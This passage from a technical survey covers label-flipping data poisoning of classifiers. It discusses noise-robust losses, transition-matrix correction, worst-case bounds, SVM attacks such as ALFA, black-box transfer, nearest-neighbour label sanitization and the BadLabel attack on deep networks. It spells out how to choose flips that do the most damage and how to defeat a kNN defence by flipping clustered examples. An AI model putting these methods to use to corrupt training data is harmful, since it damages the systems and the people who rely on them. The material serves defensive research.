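L_q = (1 − u_y^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

At q = 1 the loss equals half of mean absolute error as defined above, and as q approaches zero it approaches cross-entropy. The paper assumes that label errors depend on the true class and not on the example. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues, 2025) keeps this assumption but lets training set the balance between the two losses. Its loss moves towards mean absolute error on noisier data and stays closer to cross-entropy on cleaner data. This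 adjustment is sensible for accidental noise but may be wrong for a small targeted attack, because a dataset with 0.03% of its labels flipped looks almost perfectly clean.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) makes any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all classes. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives the multi-class "unhinged" loss, which is the average of all the logits minus the label's logit. The paper proves that, under mild conditions and apart from scaling, this is the only convex symmetric loss. A convex loss has no false minima for a simple model to get stuck in. The unhinged loss tolerates noise by continuing to give weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly, whereas mean absolute error does so by giving little weight to examples that the model classifies badly.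 The guarantee for both is exact only under uniform noise or under the extra conditions that Ghosh and colleagues set.

Other recent losses are not exactly symmetric. In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) use S-divergences, a family of statistical distances, and bound the extra risk under uniform noise. The adversarial attacks mentioned in their title are small changes to the input images, as are the attacks that Majumdar and colleagues test on the same family. Majumdar and colleagues prove that if all examples are drawn independently from one distribution, training converges to the correct class probabilities for the training data as the dataset grows. If an attacker relabelled every truck photographed on grass, a learner that converged perfectly would therefore learn to mislabel those trucks.

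Guarantees for "asymmetric" losses come closest to covering flips chosen by an adversary. A loss is asymmetric if, for any mix of labels with a single most common label, predicting that label with certainty minimizes the loss. Such a loss tolerates any noise that leaves the correct label the most likely one for every input. The error rate can otherwise vary freely between examples, and the wrong labels don't have to be equally likely. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) and *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) both build on asymmetric losses.

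*Variation-Bounded Loss* requires a somewhat larger majority. The ratio of a loss's steepest slope to its flattest must not exceed the probability of the correct label divided by the probability of the most likely wrong label. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the limit is 0.2/(0.8/9), or 2.25. For the group of 20 trucks with 15 flips, the limit is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, which no loss can meet because the ratio is never below one.

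The guarantee's condition applies to every input, so correct labels must be the majority in each group of similar examples, and a correct majority in the dataset as a whole is not enough. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to relabel suspicious texts, then trains on its answers with a symmetric loss. It describes the guarantee as holding when most of the training examples have correct labels. The 20 trucks are a counterexample, since 99.97% of the labels in that dataset are correct and the best classifier still changes.

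### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If the defender knows how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, training can account for it. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to do this with the transition matrix T, which holds these rates. Suppose the only classes are trucks and deer, 26% of trucks are labeled "deer", and all deer are labeled correctly.

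| True class | Labelled truck | Labelled deer |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Deer | 0 | 1 |

Backward correction multiplies the vector of losses by the inverse of T. The loss for an image labelled "truck" becomes 1.35 L(truck) − 0.35 L(deer), and the loss for an image labelled "deer" stays L(deer). A true truck gets the "truck" label 74% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is

0.74 · (1.35 L(truck) − 0.35 L(deer)) + 0.26 · L(deer) = L(truck),

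which is exactly the loss it would have had with a correct label. Patrini and colleagues prove that this works for any loss and any T that has an inverse. It can be unstable when T is close to having no inverse, and they suggest mixing T with the identity matrix (a matrix that describes no noise) before inverting it.

Forward correction changes the prediction instead. If the model gives an image a probability u of being a truck, the image should have the label "truck" with probability 0.74u, and training compares the given label with that probability. When the model is certain that an image is a truck, the corrected prediction still gives the label "deer" a probability of 26%, so flipped labels at that rate no longer push the model towards the wrong answer. The guarantee is weaker, since it covers only the best classifier and requires a suitable loss such as cross-entropy. But forward correction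 needs no inverse, and it did better than backward correction in most of Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

In practice the defender doesn't know T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", images that certainly belong to one class. A perfect truck can have the label "deer" only through noise, so a model trained on the noisy labels should give it probabilities that match the truck row of T. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) says that this estimate relies on strong assumptions, and an attacker could exploit them. If the attacker doesn't flip the labels of the most typical trucks, the model will predict "truck" for them with near certainty, the estimated truck row will show almost no noise, and the correction will have almost no effect.

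A perfect estimate would not solve the problem either. Suppose 1,300 of the 5,000 trucks stand on grass. Random noise could flip the labels of any 1,300 trucks to "deer", while an attacker could flip exactly the 1,300 on grass.

| | Trucks on grass labelled "deer" | Other trucks labelled "deer" | Truck row of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | about 338 of 1,300 | about 962 of 3,700 | 0.74 truck, 0.26 deer |
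| Chosen flips | 1,300 of 1,300 | 0 of 3,700 | 0.74 truck, 0.26 deer |

Both patterns have the same transition matrix, so both corrections use the same formula. With the random flips, 74% of trucks on grass are labeled "truck", so forward correction solves 0.74u = 0.74 and the model gives "truck" a probability of u = 1. With the chosen flips, none of them has that label, so u = 0 and the corrected model classifies every truck on grass as a deer. Flipping the labels of any other set of 1,300 of the 5,000 trucks gives the same matrix, and there are more than 10^1200 such sets.

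This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that a label error depends only on the true class. Patrini and colleagues call that assumption an approximation of real-world label noise and say that little is known about noise that depends on the example. A method that uses where the odd labels fall could still distinguish the two patterns in the table.

### A bound that holds for any flips

One guarantee does not depend on randomness. Suppose a loss always lies between 0 and B, and an attacker flips a share ρ of the training labels in any pattern. Let R(f) now be the average loss over the training set with correct labels, and R′(f) the average with the flipped labels. Each flip changes the loss on one example by at most B, so R(f) and R′(f) differ by at most ρB for every classifier f.

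Let f* be the classifier with the lowest R and f′ the one with the lowest R′. Then

R(f′) ≤ R′(f′) + ρB ≤ R′(f*) + ρB ≤ R(f*) + 2ρB.

The first and last steps switch between correct and flipped labels, and each adds ρB to the bound. The middle step holds because f′ has the lowest loss on the flipped labels. The attack therefore adds at most 2ρB to the clean training loss. For ρ = 3% and mean absolute error, where B = 2, this limit is 0.12.

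When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the mean absolute error on that image is at least 1. If the best classifier has zero loss on the correct labels, the attacker can make the trained classifier mislabel at most 12% of the training images. The same calculation for generalized cross-entropy shows how this bound changes as the loss approaches cross-entropy.

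| q | Largest possible loss | Smallest loss on a misclassified image | Most images misclassified at 3% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.67 | 90% |

For cross-entropy, B is infinite, so there is no bound. The unhinged loss also has no bound if the logits can grow without limit, so it has no general protection against chosen flips even though it is exactly tolerant of uniform noise. Squared error is bounded but not symmetric. It belongs to Jana and Ghosh's family, and with ten classes and 3% uniform noise, their theorem limits its extra risk to 0.031. The limit for arbitrary flips is 0.12, about four times as high. Backward correction can weaken the general bound. In the truck and deer example, one flip can change mean absolute error by at most 2 without the correction and 2.7 with it.

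The bound of 2ρB for mean absolute error is tight without further assumptions. Suppose that 6% of the training images look alike to the model and an attacker flips the labels of just over half of them, which is 3% of the dataset. A model trained with mean absolute error learns the majority label and misclassifies the whole group. The clean loss rises by 0.06 × 2 = 0.12, which equals the bound.

The bound limits an average over the whole training set, so it can be useless for a small part of it. If the entire 0.12 fell on one CIFAR-10 class, a tenth of the data, that class's average loss could rise by 1.2, enough to misclassify 60% of the class with complete certainty. For any group smaller than 6% of the data, the bound allows every member to be misclassified. In the group of 20 trucks, flipping 11 labels is enough to mislabel a majority. Those 11 flips are 0.022% of a dataset of 50,000,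 so the bound is 0.00088. Misclassifying all 20 trucks raises the average loss by only 0.0008, which is within the bound.

R is an average over ordinary training images, so it doesn't cover images with the trigger. Two classifiers can agree on every ordinary training image and disagree on every triggered one. The published attack on trucks shows a similar effect, although its network was trained without a robust loss. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, but the network classified nearly every triggered truck as a deer. To guarantee a particular prediction, a defender needs a certificate for that prediction.

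The bound applies to the classifier with the lowest loss, which training may not find in practice. On a set of tissue images, Majumdar and colleagues found that training with mean absolute error gave 78.5% accuracy with correct labels and 48.8% with 10% of labels flipped at random. Accuracy stayed stable with most of the other losses they tried, so the drop probably came from the difficulty of training with mean absolute error.

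### Random and chosen errors in learning theory

Learning theorists have studied the same contrast since the 1980s, mostly for problems with two classes. In the standard setting, an unknown rule from a known family labels randomly drawn examples, and the learner looks for a classifier with low error on new ones. Noise models differ in how the corrupted labels are chosen and in whether the adversary can also change the examples.

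Random classification noise flips each label at random with the same probability η. Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that a learner can still reach any desired accuracy as long as η is below one half. A classifier with true error e disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels, so the classifier with the fewest disagreements is also the most accurate. This is the formula for symmetric losses with K = 2 and a loss that counts mistakes. In Angluin and Laird's bound for a finite family of classifiers, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Noise of 40% requires 25 times as many examples as no noise, and noise of 49% requires 2,500 times as many.

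Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. Each example is selected at random with probability β, and an adversary can replace both the selected example and its label with anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β) under this noise, however much data it has. When β is 3%, that bound is about 3.1%. Because this adversary can also replace the images, the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can only change labels.

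An attacker who changes only labels but chooses which ones corresponds to agnostic label noise, in which the noisy labels need not follow any pattern. The lowest error a learner can guarantee in this setting is 2ρ. Suppose that one kind of image makes up 6% of the data and that two candidate rules differ only on it, one calling it a truck and the other a deer. An attacker who can flip 3% of all labels (ρ = 3%) can flip half the labels on these images under either rule. The labels are then evenly split in both cases, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct. Whichever label it picks, it is wrong on 6% of the data under one of the two rules. Choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels guarantees an error of at most 2ρ, apart from sampling error, which matches this lower limit.

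The label attacker has the higher error floor, even though it can't change the images, because it can use all its flips where they do the most harm. The malicious adversary can corrupt only the examples at randomly chosen positions.

Massart noise lies between random and agnostic noise. An adversary can set a different flip probability for each example, but none can exceed some η below one half. This is equivalent to giving the adversary a random share η of the labels and letting it choose which of those to flip.

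| Noise model | Who picks the positions | Can examples change? | Lowest error a learner can guarantee at a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Chance | No | 0 |
| Massart | Chance offers, the adversary accepts or declines | No | 0 |
| Agnostic, label-only | The adversary | No | 6% |
| Malicious | Chance | Yes | 3.1% |

The last column assumes unlimited data and computing time. Under Massart noise, the correct label is always the more likely one, so a learner with enough data can identify it. For two classes, asymmetric losses require the same condition.

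In crowdsourcing, the distinction depends on who chooses the images each worker labels. Suppose that a colluding group labels 3% of a dataset. If the platform assigns images at random, the group is a Massart adversary. It would receive about 150 of the 5,000 truck images, fewer than the 1,297 truck labels that the published attack changes, and its chance of receiving 11 or more of a given 20 similar images is about two in a trillion. If workers choose their own images, the group can target specific ones, and the 6% floor applies.

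### Halfspaces and the cost of computing

A learner may have enough information to find a good classifier but still take impossibly long to find it. Most of this theory concerns halfspaces, which are classifiers that split the examples with a flat boundary, as logistic regression does.

Random label noise can be handled, but only with the right algorithm. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala gave an efficient one for halfspaces in 1996. Minimising a standard convex loss can fail. Long and Servedio (2010) constructed datasets on which a small amount of random noise causes a large class of convex methods to fail, and Patrini and colleagues describe the resulting classifiers as akin to random guessing. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that this result does not apply to the two-class unhinged loss because, unlike most losses, it has no lower bound.

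In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found the first efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces with Massart noise under any distribution of examples. In this noise model, an adversary can flip each label with a different probability, up to a maximum of η. The algorithm guarantees an error close to η, measured on the noisy labels. If the adversary flips the labels of a few examples with a probability of 30% and hardly touches the others, the average noise might be 1%, but the guaranteed error is still close to 30%. Later work gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm of a very broad type can do much better.

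Agnostic noise is even harder to handle. In 2006, Guruswami and Raghavendra and, independently, Feldman and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace that agrees with 51% of the labels, even when some halfspace agrees with 99%. Choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements, which achieves the 2ρ guarantee, is therefore intractable in the worst case.

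These hardness results allow arbitrary arrangements of examples, and much better guarantees are possible for well-behaved ones. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio (2005) showed that if the examples follow a bell curve in every direction, fitting a polynomial to the labels comes within any chosen ε of the best halfspace's error. The running time rises steeply as ε shrinks. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2014) gave a faster method for log-concave distributions, a family that includes bell curves and uniform distributions over convex shapes. It finds a rough boundary, refits using only the examples near it, and repeats in narrower bands. For boundaries through the centre of the data, its error stays within a constant multiple of the flip rate, even if an attacker chooses every flip. For Massart noise under similar assumptions, efficient algorithms can approach the correct halfspace itself.

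These are the best positive results against chosen label flips, but they assume that the data follow a log-concave distribution, which has a single central mass. This rules out the arrangement that helps an attacker most, a tight cluster of near-duplicates apart from the rest of the data. Photographs often form such clusters. The results also cover only overall error, so an attacker can change the answer on a few chosen inputs without contradicting them.

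## Experiments on support vector machines and other linear classifiers

Efficient algorithms can limit the damage from chosen flips when the data follow a convenient distribution, but real data may not. Since 2011, researchers have measured the damage on real data directly, mostly with support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b for each example and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the score, so its boundary is flat. Training minimizes

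½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

Each term in the sum is the hinge loss of one example. It is zero if the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and it grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. The constant C sets how much these losses matter compared with keeping w small. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two examples, lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, which equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.

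Two properties made SVMs practical first targets. Training has a single best solution and is fast on a few hundred examples, so an attacker can retrain the model many times. The attacker can also calculate the effect of a flip, because the trained model is an explicit sum over the training labels:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here k is the kernel, and each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Examples well clear of the boundary have zero weight, so the others, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, treated labels as real numbers and worked out how the weights respond to a tiny change in a label. Support vectors with weights strictly between 0 and C lie exactly on the margin, where the hinge loss reaches zero, and they must stay there after the change. This gives a small set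 of linear equations. The solution holds only while the same examples remain support vectors, so the attack retrains the SVM after every step.

### The attacker's two-level problem

With a budget of L flips, the attacker looks for labels z that

maximize the test error of f_z, with at most L of the zᵢ different from yᵢ,

where f_z minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The attacker's problem contains the learner's ordinary training as a sub-problem, so evaluating one set of label flips takes one training run. The attacker also doesn't have the future test examples, so it replaces the test loss with the loss on the original training labels or on a separate validation set.

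Trying every set of flips is infeasible even for small datasets. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 training examples by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. At a million training runs per second, the search would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ years. Scoring each flip once and taking the top 20 doesn't solve the problem, because each flip changes the classifier and so changes the effect of the others.

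Finding the smallest attack on a single prediction is also computationally hard in general. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows only that the model will be linear. They prove that finding the fewest label flips that would let such a model assign a desired class to one test example is NP-complete. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in a network, and converts it into a dataset in which choosing a node means flipping a label.

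If C is small enough, each training label contributes a fixed amount to the score of a test example, whatever the other labels are. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that it is then optimal to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a score of 10. A flip reverses the sign of a contribution, so flipping the 5 lowers the score to 0, and flipping the 3 as well lowers it to −6. No single flip makes the score negative, so at least two flips are needed. With a larger C, the weights change after each flip, and this ordering no longer guarantees the minimum number of flips.

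### Which flips do the most damage

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, used a heuristic search that generated many candidate sets of label flips and kept the one that caused the highest test error. The search favoured examples that an SVM trained on the clean labels classified confidently, because flipping one of these can turn an example with no influence on the boundary into a support vector. It also coordinated the flips in the two classes so that they would rotate the boundary in the same direction.

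Later attacks searched in other ways, and researchers compared them with three simple strategies.

| Strategy | How it chooses flips |
|---|---|
| Random | Every label has the same chance |
| Nearest-first | Examples closest to the clean boundary, as a careless labeller might |
| Furthest-first | Examples furthest from the clean boundary |
| ALFA | Labels that fit the clean model badly but would fit the attacked model well |
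| ALFA-tilt | The candidate set that rotates the boundary most |
| ALFA-cr | Gradual label changes that raise the loss fastest, rounded to whole flips |
| Correlated clusters | Groups of flips grown step by step, with retraining to measure the error |

ALFA, an attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, alternates between two easy problems: training an SVM on the current labels, and choosing the flips that best separate the attacked model's loss from the clean model's. It usually converges within five to ten rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 examples.

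The first test of the attack used artificial two-dimensional data, with 100 training examples and 20 adversarial label flips. The test error of an RBF SVM rose from 3.2% to 32.4% when the true boundary was a line, and from 5.1% to 40.8% when it was a parabola. Twenty random flips hardly changed the error.

They then took 200 training examples from each of ten real datasets and measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the test error reached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The averages over the ten datasets are below.

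| Strategy | Flips needed, linear SVM | Flips needed, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-first | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest-first | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA | 27% | 11% |

At the same flip rate, the harm to both models depended a great deal on which labels were flipped. Mistakes on borderline examples, which people are most likely to make by accident, did the least harm. For linear SVMs, ALFA was hardly better than flipping the furthest examples, and on one DNA-sequence dataset even random flips needed a slightly smaller budget than ALFA. ALFA's advantage was clear only for RBF SVMs, whose boundaries can bend around individual examples.

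The RBF figures probably overstate the danger. On one dataset, randomly flipping just 6.6% of the labels raised the error to 50%, which suggests that the model was barely better than guessing even without the flips. The training sets were also very small. The average share of labels that ALFA had to flip against RBF SVMs rose from 8% with 100 training examples to 11% with 200 and 13% with 300. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant.

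Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used 500 training examples from each of five real datasets and tuned every SVM by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimized attacks pushed the test error to almost 50%, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. The correlated clusters attack was often the strongest but took much longer to compute. ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as well on two of the datasets.

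The same experiments show why a defence against one kind of corruption may not help against another. Earlier theory recommended bounded kernels, such as RBF, because they limit the influence of extreme feature values. An attacker who changes only labels doesn't need extreme values, and the more flexible RBF boundary could make an SVM easier to damage.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which examples an attacker should flip. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot and that flipping influential support vectors does more harm. In the ten-dataset comparison, however, flipping the examples nearest the boundary first did the least damage, though those examples aren't necessarily the influential ones. The most damaging flips may well differ from the best hidden ones, but the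 comparison didn't measure how easily a defender could spot the flips.

### A noise-tolerant SVM

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also proposed a defence that assumes every label flips independently with the same probability μ. SVM training can use the labels only through the pairwise products yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), so the defence replaces these products with values that allow for the noise.

Each label flips sign with probability μ, so the expected product of the noisy labels of two different examples is (1 − 2μ)² times the product of their correct labels. A label multiplied by itself is always 1, even if it has been flipped. The noise-tolerant SVM therefore multiplies all the terms for pairs of different examples by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the terms for single examples unchanged. The factor is 0.64 at μ = 10% and 0.36 at μ = 20%.

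Terms for single examples now count for relatively more, which penalizes putting a large weight on any one label. The trained classifier therefore relies on more examples, and a few random errors do less harm.

The correction assumes that labels flip independently, but an attacker chooses which ones to flip. If an attacker flips the labels of two similar examples, the minus signs cancel and the product of the labels stays the same, so the correction treats the pair as if both labels were correct. With independent flips at a 10% rate, both labels in a given pair would be flipped only 1% of the time, but an attacker can flip both labels in every pair in a group.

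Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack this SVM. They report that the SVM resisted random flips but that the attack still degraded it greatly, though they give no error rates. This is an early experimental example of a defence that works against the noise it assumes but fails against optimized flips.

### Attacks on an unknown model

The SVM attacks assume that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the victim will use. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. The attacker designs the flips against a substitute model and hopes they also work on the victim's model.

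The attacker first chooses a target boundary with weights w*, obtained by training on the data with every label reversed to lower overall accuracy, or on chosen inputs with the desired labels to change particular predictions. The attack then adjusts the flips to align the trained weights w as closely as possible with w*. Since w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, it approximates the effect of changing label i as αᵢxᵢ, which is much simpler than solving for how all the weights respond. It retrains the substitute model after each adjustment.

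On W8a, a dataset of 10,000 examples, flipping 30% of the labels, chosen by the attacker, reduced an SVM's accuracy from 90% to 30%. The attack was more effective than ALFA and the best of 50 random sets of flips. In a two-class problem, 30% accuracy means that the attack reversed most of the classifier's answers.

Zhao, An and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by designing attacks against five substitute models and trying each attack on eight types of model. The table lists some of the accuracies for Spambase, a collection of emails, with 30% of the labels flipped.

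| Substitute model | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 45% | 47% | 55% | 35% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 48% | 67% | 33% |
| RBF SVM | 83% | 81% | 54% | 78% |

An attack designed for one linear model worked about as well on another, but attacks designed for an RBF SVM transferred poorly to linear models. On the Skin dataset, one such attack reduced the accuracy of an RBF SVM to 38% but left a linear SVM at 94%. The likely reason is that different linear methods learn similar boundaries, so the same label flips rotate all of them, whereas flips that bend a curved boundary in one place may barely move a flat one.

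The results for nearest-neighbour classifiers probably don't show that the attacks transfer, although they look as if they do. Accuracy was between 69% and 71% under almost every attack. Zhao, An and colleagues appear to have measured it on the training examples, using MATLAB's default of one neighbour. Such a model matches each example to itself and returns its stored label, so it would score 70% whichever 30% of the labels were flipped. The results for linear models don't have this problem, since a linear model can't store each label separately.

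Keeping the learning algorithm secret is therefore weak protection for a linear model. But the attacker in these experiments knew all the training data, whereas an attacker in a crowd of labellers might see only a small part of it.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Zhao, An and colleagues noticed that the flipped points in their two-dimensional examples formed clusters, mostly of extreme points. They suggested that a defender who finds one attacked point should check its neighbours. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) built a defence that uses the neighbours' labels. They expected damaging flips to be far from the decision boundary and therefore surrounded by points with the other label.

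The defense was tested against a greedy attack. At each step, the attack tries flipping each remaining label on its own, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a validation set. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 1,810 training runs. Choosing 1,500 flips among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 this way would take about 74 million, so attacks on deep networks need other methods.

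The defence finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example, not counting the example itself. If the most common label makes up at least a fraction η of the neighbours, the example takes that label. The main experiments used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always makes up at least half the neighbours, so the threshold had no effect and every example took the majority label of its neighbours.

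Paudice and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 examples from each of three datasets, repeating each test with ten random splits. With 20% of the labels flipped, the test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on emails. After relabelling, the error was close to that on clean data for the cancer records and emails, and only slightly higher for the digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly.

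This is a strong result against this attack, but the attacker ignored the defence when choosing the flips. The defender also chose k using 100 validation examples with trusted labels, as many examples as in the training set. Larger values of k worked better when many labels were wrong, and smaller values were slightly better when few or none were. The experiments didn't include random flips, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the pattern of flips.

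A better-informed attacker could flip labels within a group of similar examples, as in the earlier example of 20 near-identical trucks. Suppose k is 5 and η is 0.6, and six spam messages from one campaign are closer to each other than to any other message. Each message's five nearest neighbours are then the other five. The attacker changes some of the six labels to "normal".

| Labels flipped | Neighbours of a flipped message | Neighbours of an unflipped message | Wrong labels after one pass |
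|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 spam | 4 spam, 1 normal | 0 |
| 2 | 4 spam, 1 normal | 3 spam, 2 normal | 0 |
| 3 | 3 spam, 2 normal | 2 spam, 3 normal | 3 |
| 4 | 2 spam, 3 normal | 1 spam, 4 normal | 6 |
| 5 | 1 spam, 4 normal | 5 normal | 6 |
| 6 | 5 normal | none | 6 |

The rule corrects an isolated flip. With three flips, it corrects the three wrong labels but changes the three correct ones to "normal", and a second pass would reverse both changes. With four flips, it changes the last two correct labels, leaving all six wrong.

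A larger k helps if the surrounding messages are correctly labelled spam. With k = 15 and all six labels in the group flipped, each message has five "normal" neighbours and ten spam neighbours, so spam's share is 0.67 and the rule restores every label. The attacker can respond by flipping all the labels in a larger group. In a group of eight, each message then has seven "normal" neighbours and eight spam neighbours, and spam's share of 0.53 is too low for the rule to restore the labels.

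Increasing k further would also change correct labels. Six genuine newsletters that happen to look like spam would have the same neighbours as the six flipped messages, so the rule could not distinguish them and would relabel the newsletters as spam. Paudice and colleagues left attacks with colluding examples to future work, saying that these attacks would need more advanced defences.

### Larger datasets and single predictions

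Most of these experiments focus on overall error and use a few hundred training examples. Gupta and colleagues studied individual predictions on 15 two-class datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples. They calculated lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of flips because the exact number is hard to find.

The upper limit on the number of flips needed comes from adding many copies of the test example, with the desired wrong label, to the training data, training a linear classifier on the result, and counting the original labels that it gets wrong. Flipping those labels produces a dataset that the classifier fits perfectly while giving the test example the desired label. The upper limit averaged between 1% and 31% of the training labels, depending on the dataset. In one case, two flips were enough for a linear classifier to fit all the training labels and classify a handwritten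 0 as a 4.

Even if such a classifier exists, the victim's training may not find it. Gupta and colleagues made the flips and trained new classifiers on the altered data. On eight of the 15 datasets, the test example got the desired label more than 90% of the time, but these attacks typically required flipping a large share of the labels. On the handwritten digits, the attack flipped an average of only 11 of the 1,404 labels and worked 17% of the time. On census records, it flipped about 3% of the labels and worked 33% of the time.

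An attacker who knows the victim's model may need to flip far fewer labels. On one set of short texts, an older method that uses the model and its loss function needed fewer than 100 flips on average and succeeded 61% of the time. The method that uses only the fact that the model is linear needed 1,758 flips on average and succeeded 99% of the time.

The smallest number of label flips that would change a given prediction remains uncertain in most of these cases. The average lower limit on this number was less than one on 11 of the 15 datasets.

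## Noise-robust training of deep networks under worst-case flips

An attacker can retrain an SVM after every candidate flip, but a deep network may take hours to train even once. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) avoided repeated retraining by choosing all their flips from a single training run. They then tested 11 noise-robust training methods on the flipped labels. At a flip rate of 20%, most of the methods still did better than ordinary training. At 40%, most had lost that advantage, and at 60%, nearly all did worse than ordinary training.

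### How BadLabel chooses its flips

The attack starts from a dataset with correct labels and trains an ordinary network on it. Along the way it keeps a score for every pair of an image and a class, which makes 500,000 scores for CIFAR-10. The scores start at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After each epoch t, the attack updates them all:

z_{t+1} = z_t − α ∇_Y ℓ(Y, f_t(X)).

Here f_t is the network at epoch t, X the images, Y the labels (each a row of zeros with a single 1), ℓ the cross-entropy loss and α a small step size. The gradient measures how fast the loss would grow if the label moved towards each class. For a class with predicted probability p, the gradient is −log p, so each update adds α log p to that class's score. A class that the network gives a low probability epoch after epoch ends up with a very low score.

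After 120 epochs, the attack sorts the images by their lowest class score. Starting with the lowest, it relabels each image as its lowest-scoring class until it has used up the flip budget. The table shows one update for two images of trucks, using invented probabilities and α = 0.1, and omits the rescaling that follows each update.

| | Truck | Car | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck: probability | 0.98 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
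| Typical truck: change in score | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.92 |
| Truck that resembles a car: probability | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Truck that resembles a car: change in score | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

The attack would flip the typical truck first and label it "deer". Only images that the network classifies very confidently have a class with such a low probability, so the flips fall far from the class boundaries. Similar images also get similar probabilities, so they tend to share a lowest-scoring class, and whole clusters of images get the same wrong label. In contrast, the instance-dependent noise that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison has most of its errors near the boundaries.

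### Wrong labels that the network learns first

Loss-based filters depend on networks fitting correct labels before wrong ones. But Zhang and colleagues found that with 40% BadLabel flips on CIFAR-10, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones after five epochs, and by the tenth epoch the losses of the two groups were almost indistinguishable.

The likely reason is that the attack flips the labels of easy images and leaves those of hard images correct. The most typical trucks now share a wrong label with their neighbours, while the more unusual trucks keep their correct labels. The network still learns the simplest pattern first, but that pattern is now the wrong label the attacker gave to typical trucks. The 15 wrong labels among 20 near-identical trucks in the earlier example had the same effect on a small scale.

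Flips far from the boundary may be easy to spot with an SVM, as Bal and colleagues argue, but a deep network's losses don't reveal BadLabel's flips at this flip rate. Losses can also fail to reveal wrong labels when there is no attacker. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on some settings because a wrong label that was plausible for a degraded image was as easy to fit as a correct one.

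Ordinary training on BadLabel gives a test accuracy close to the share of correct labels in the training data.

| Flip rate | Share of correct labels | Ordinary training, BadLabel | Ordinary training, symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.8% | 79.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 17.8% | 43.0% |

This is roughly what one would expect if the network learned the flips as a general rule and applied it to test images. Symmetric errors are too scattered to form such a rule, so accuracy at the network's best epoch, which the table shows, stays above the share of correct labels. Accuracy falls later in training as the network memorises the errors.

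### Eleven methods on the same flips

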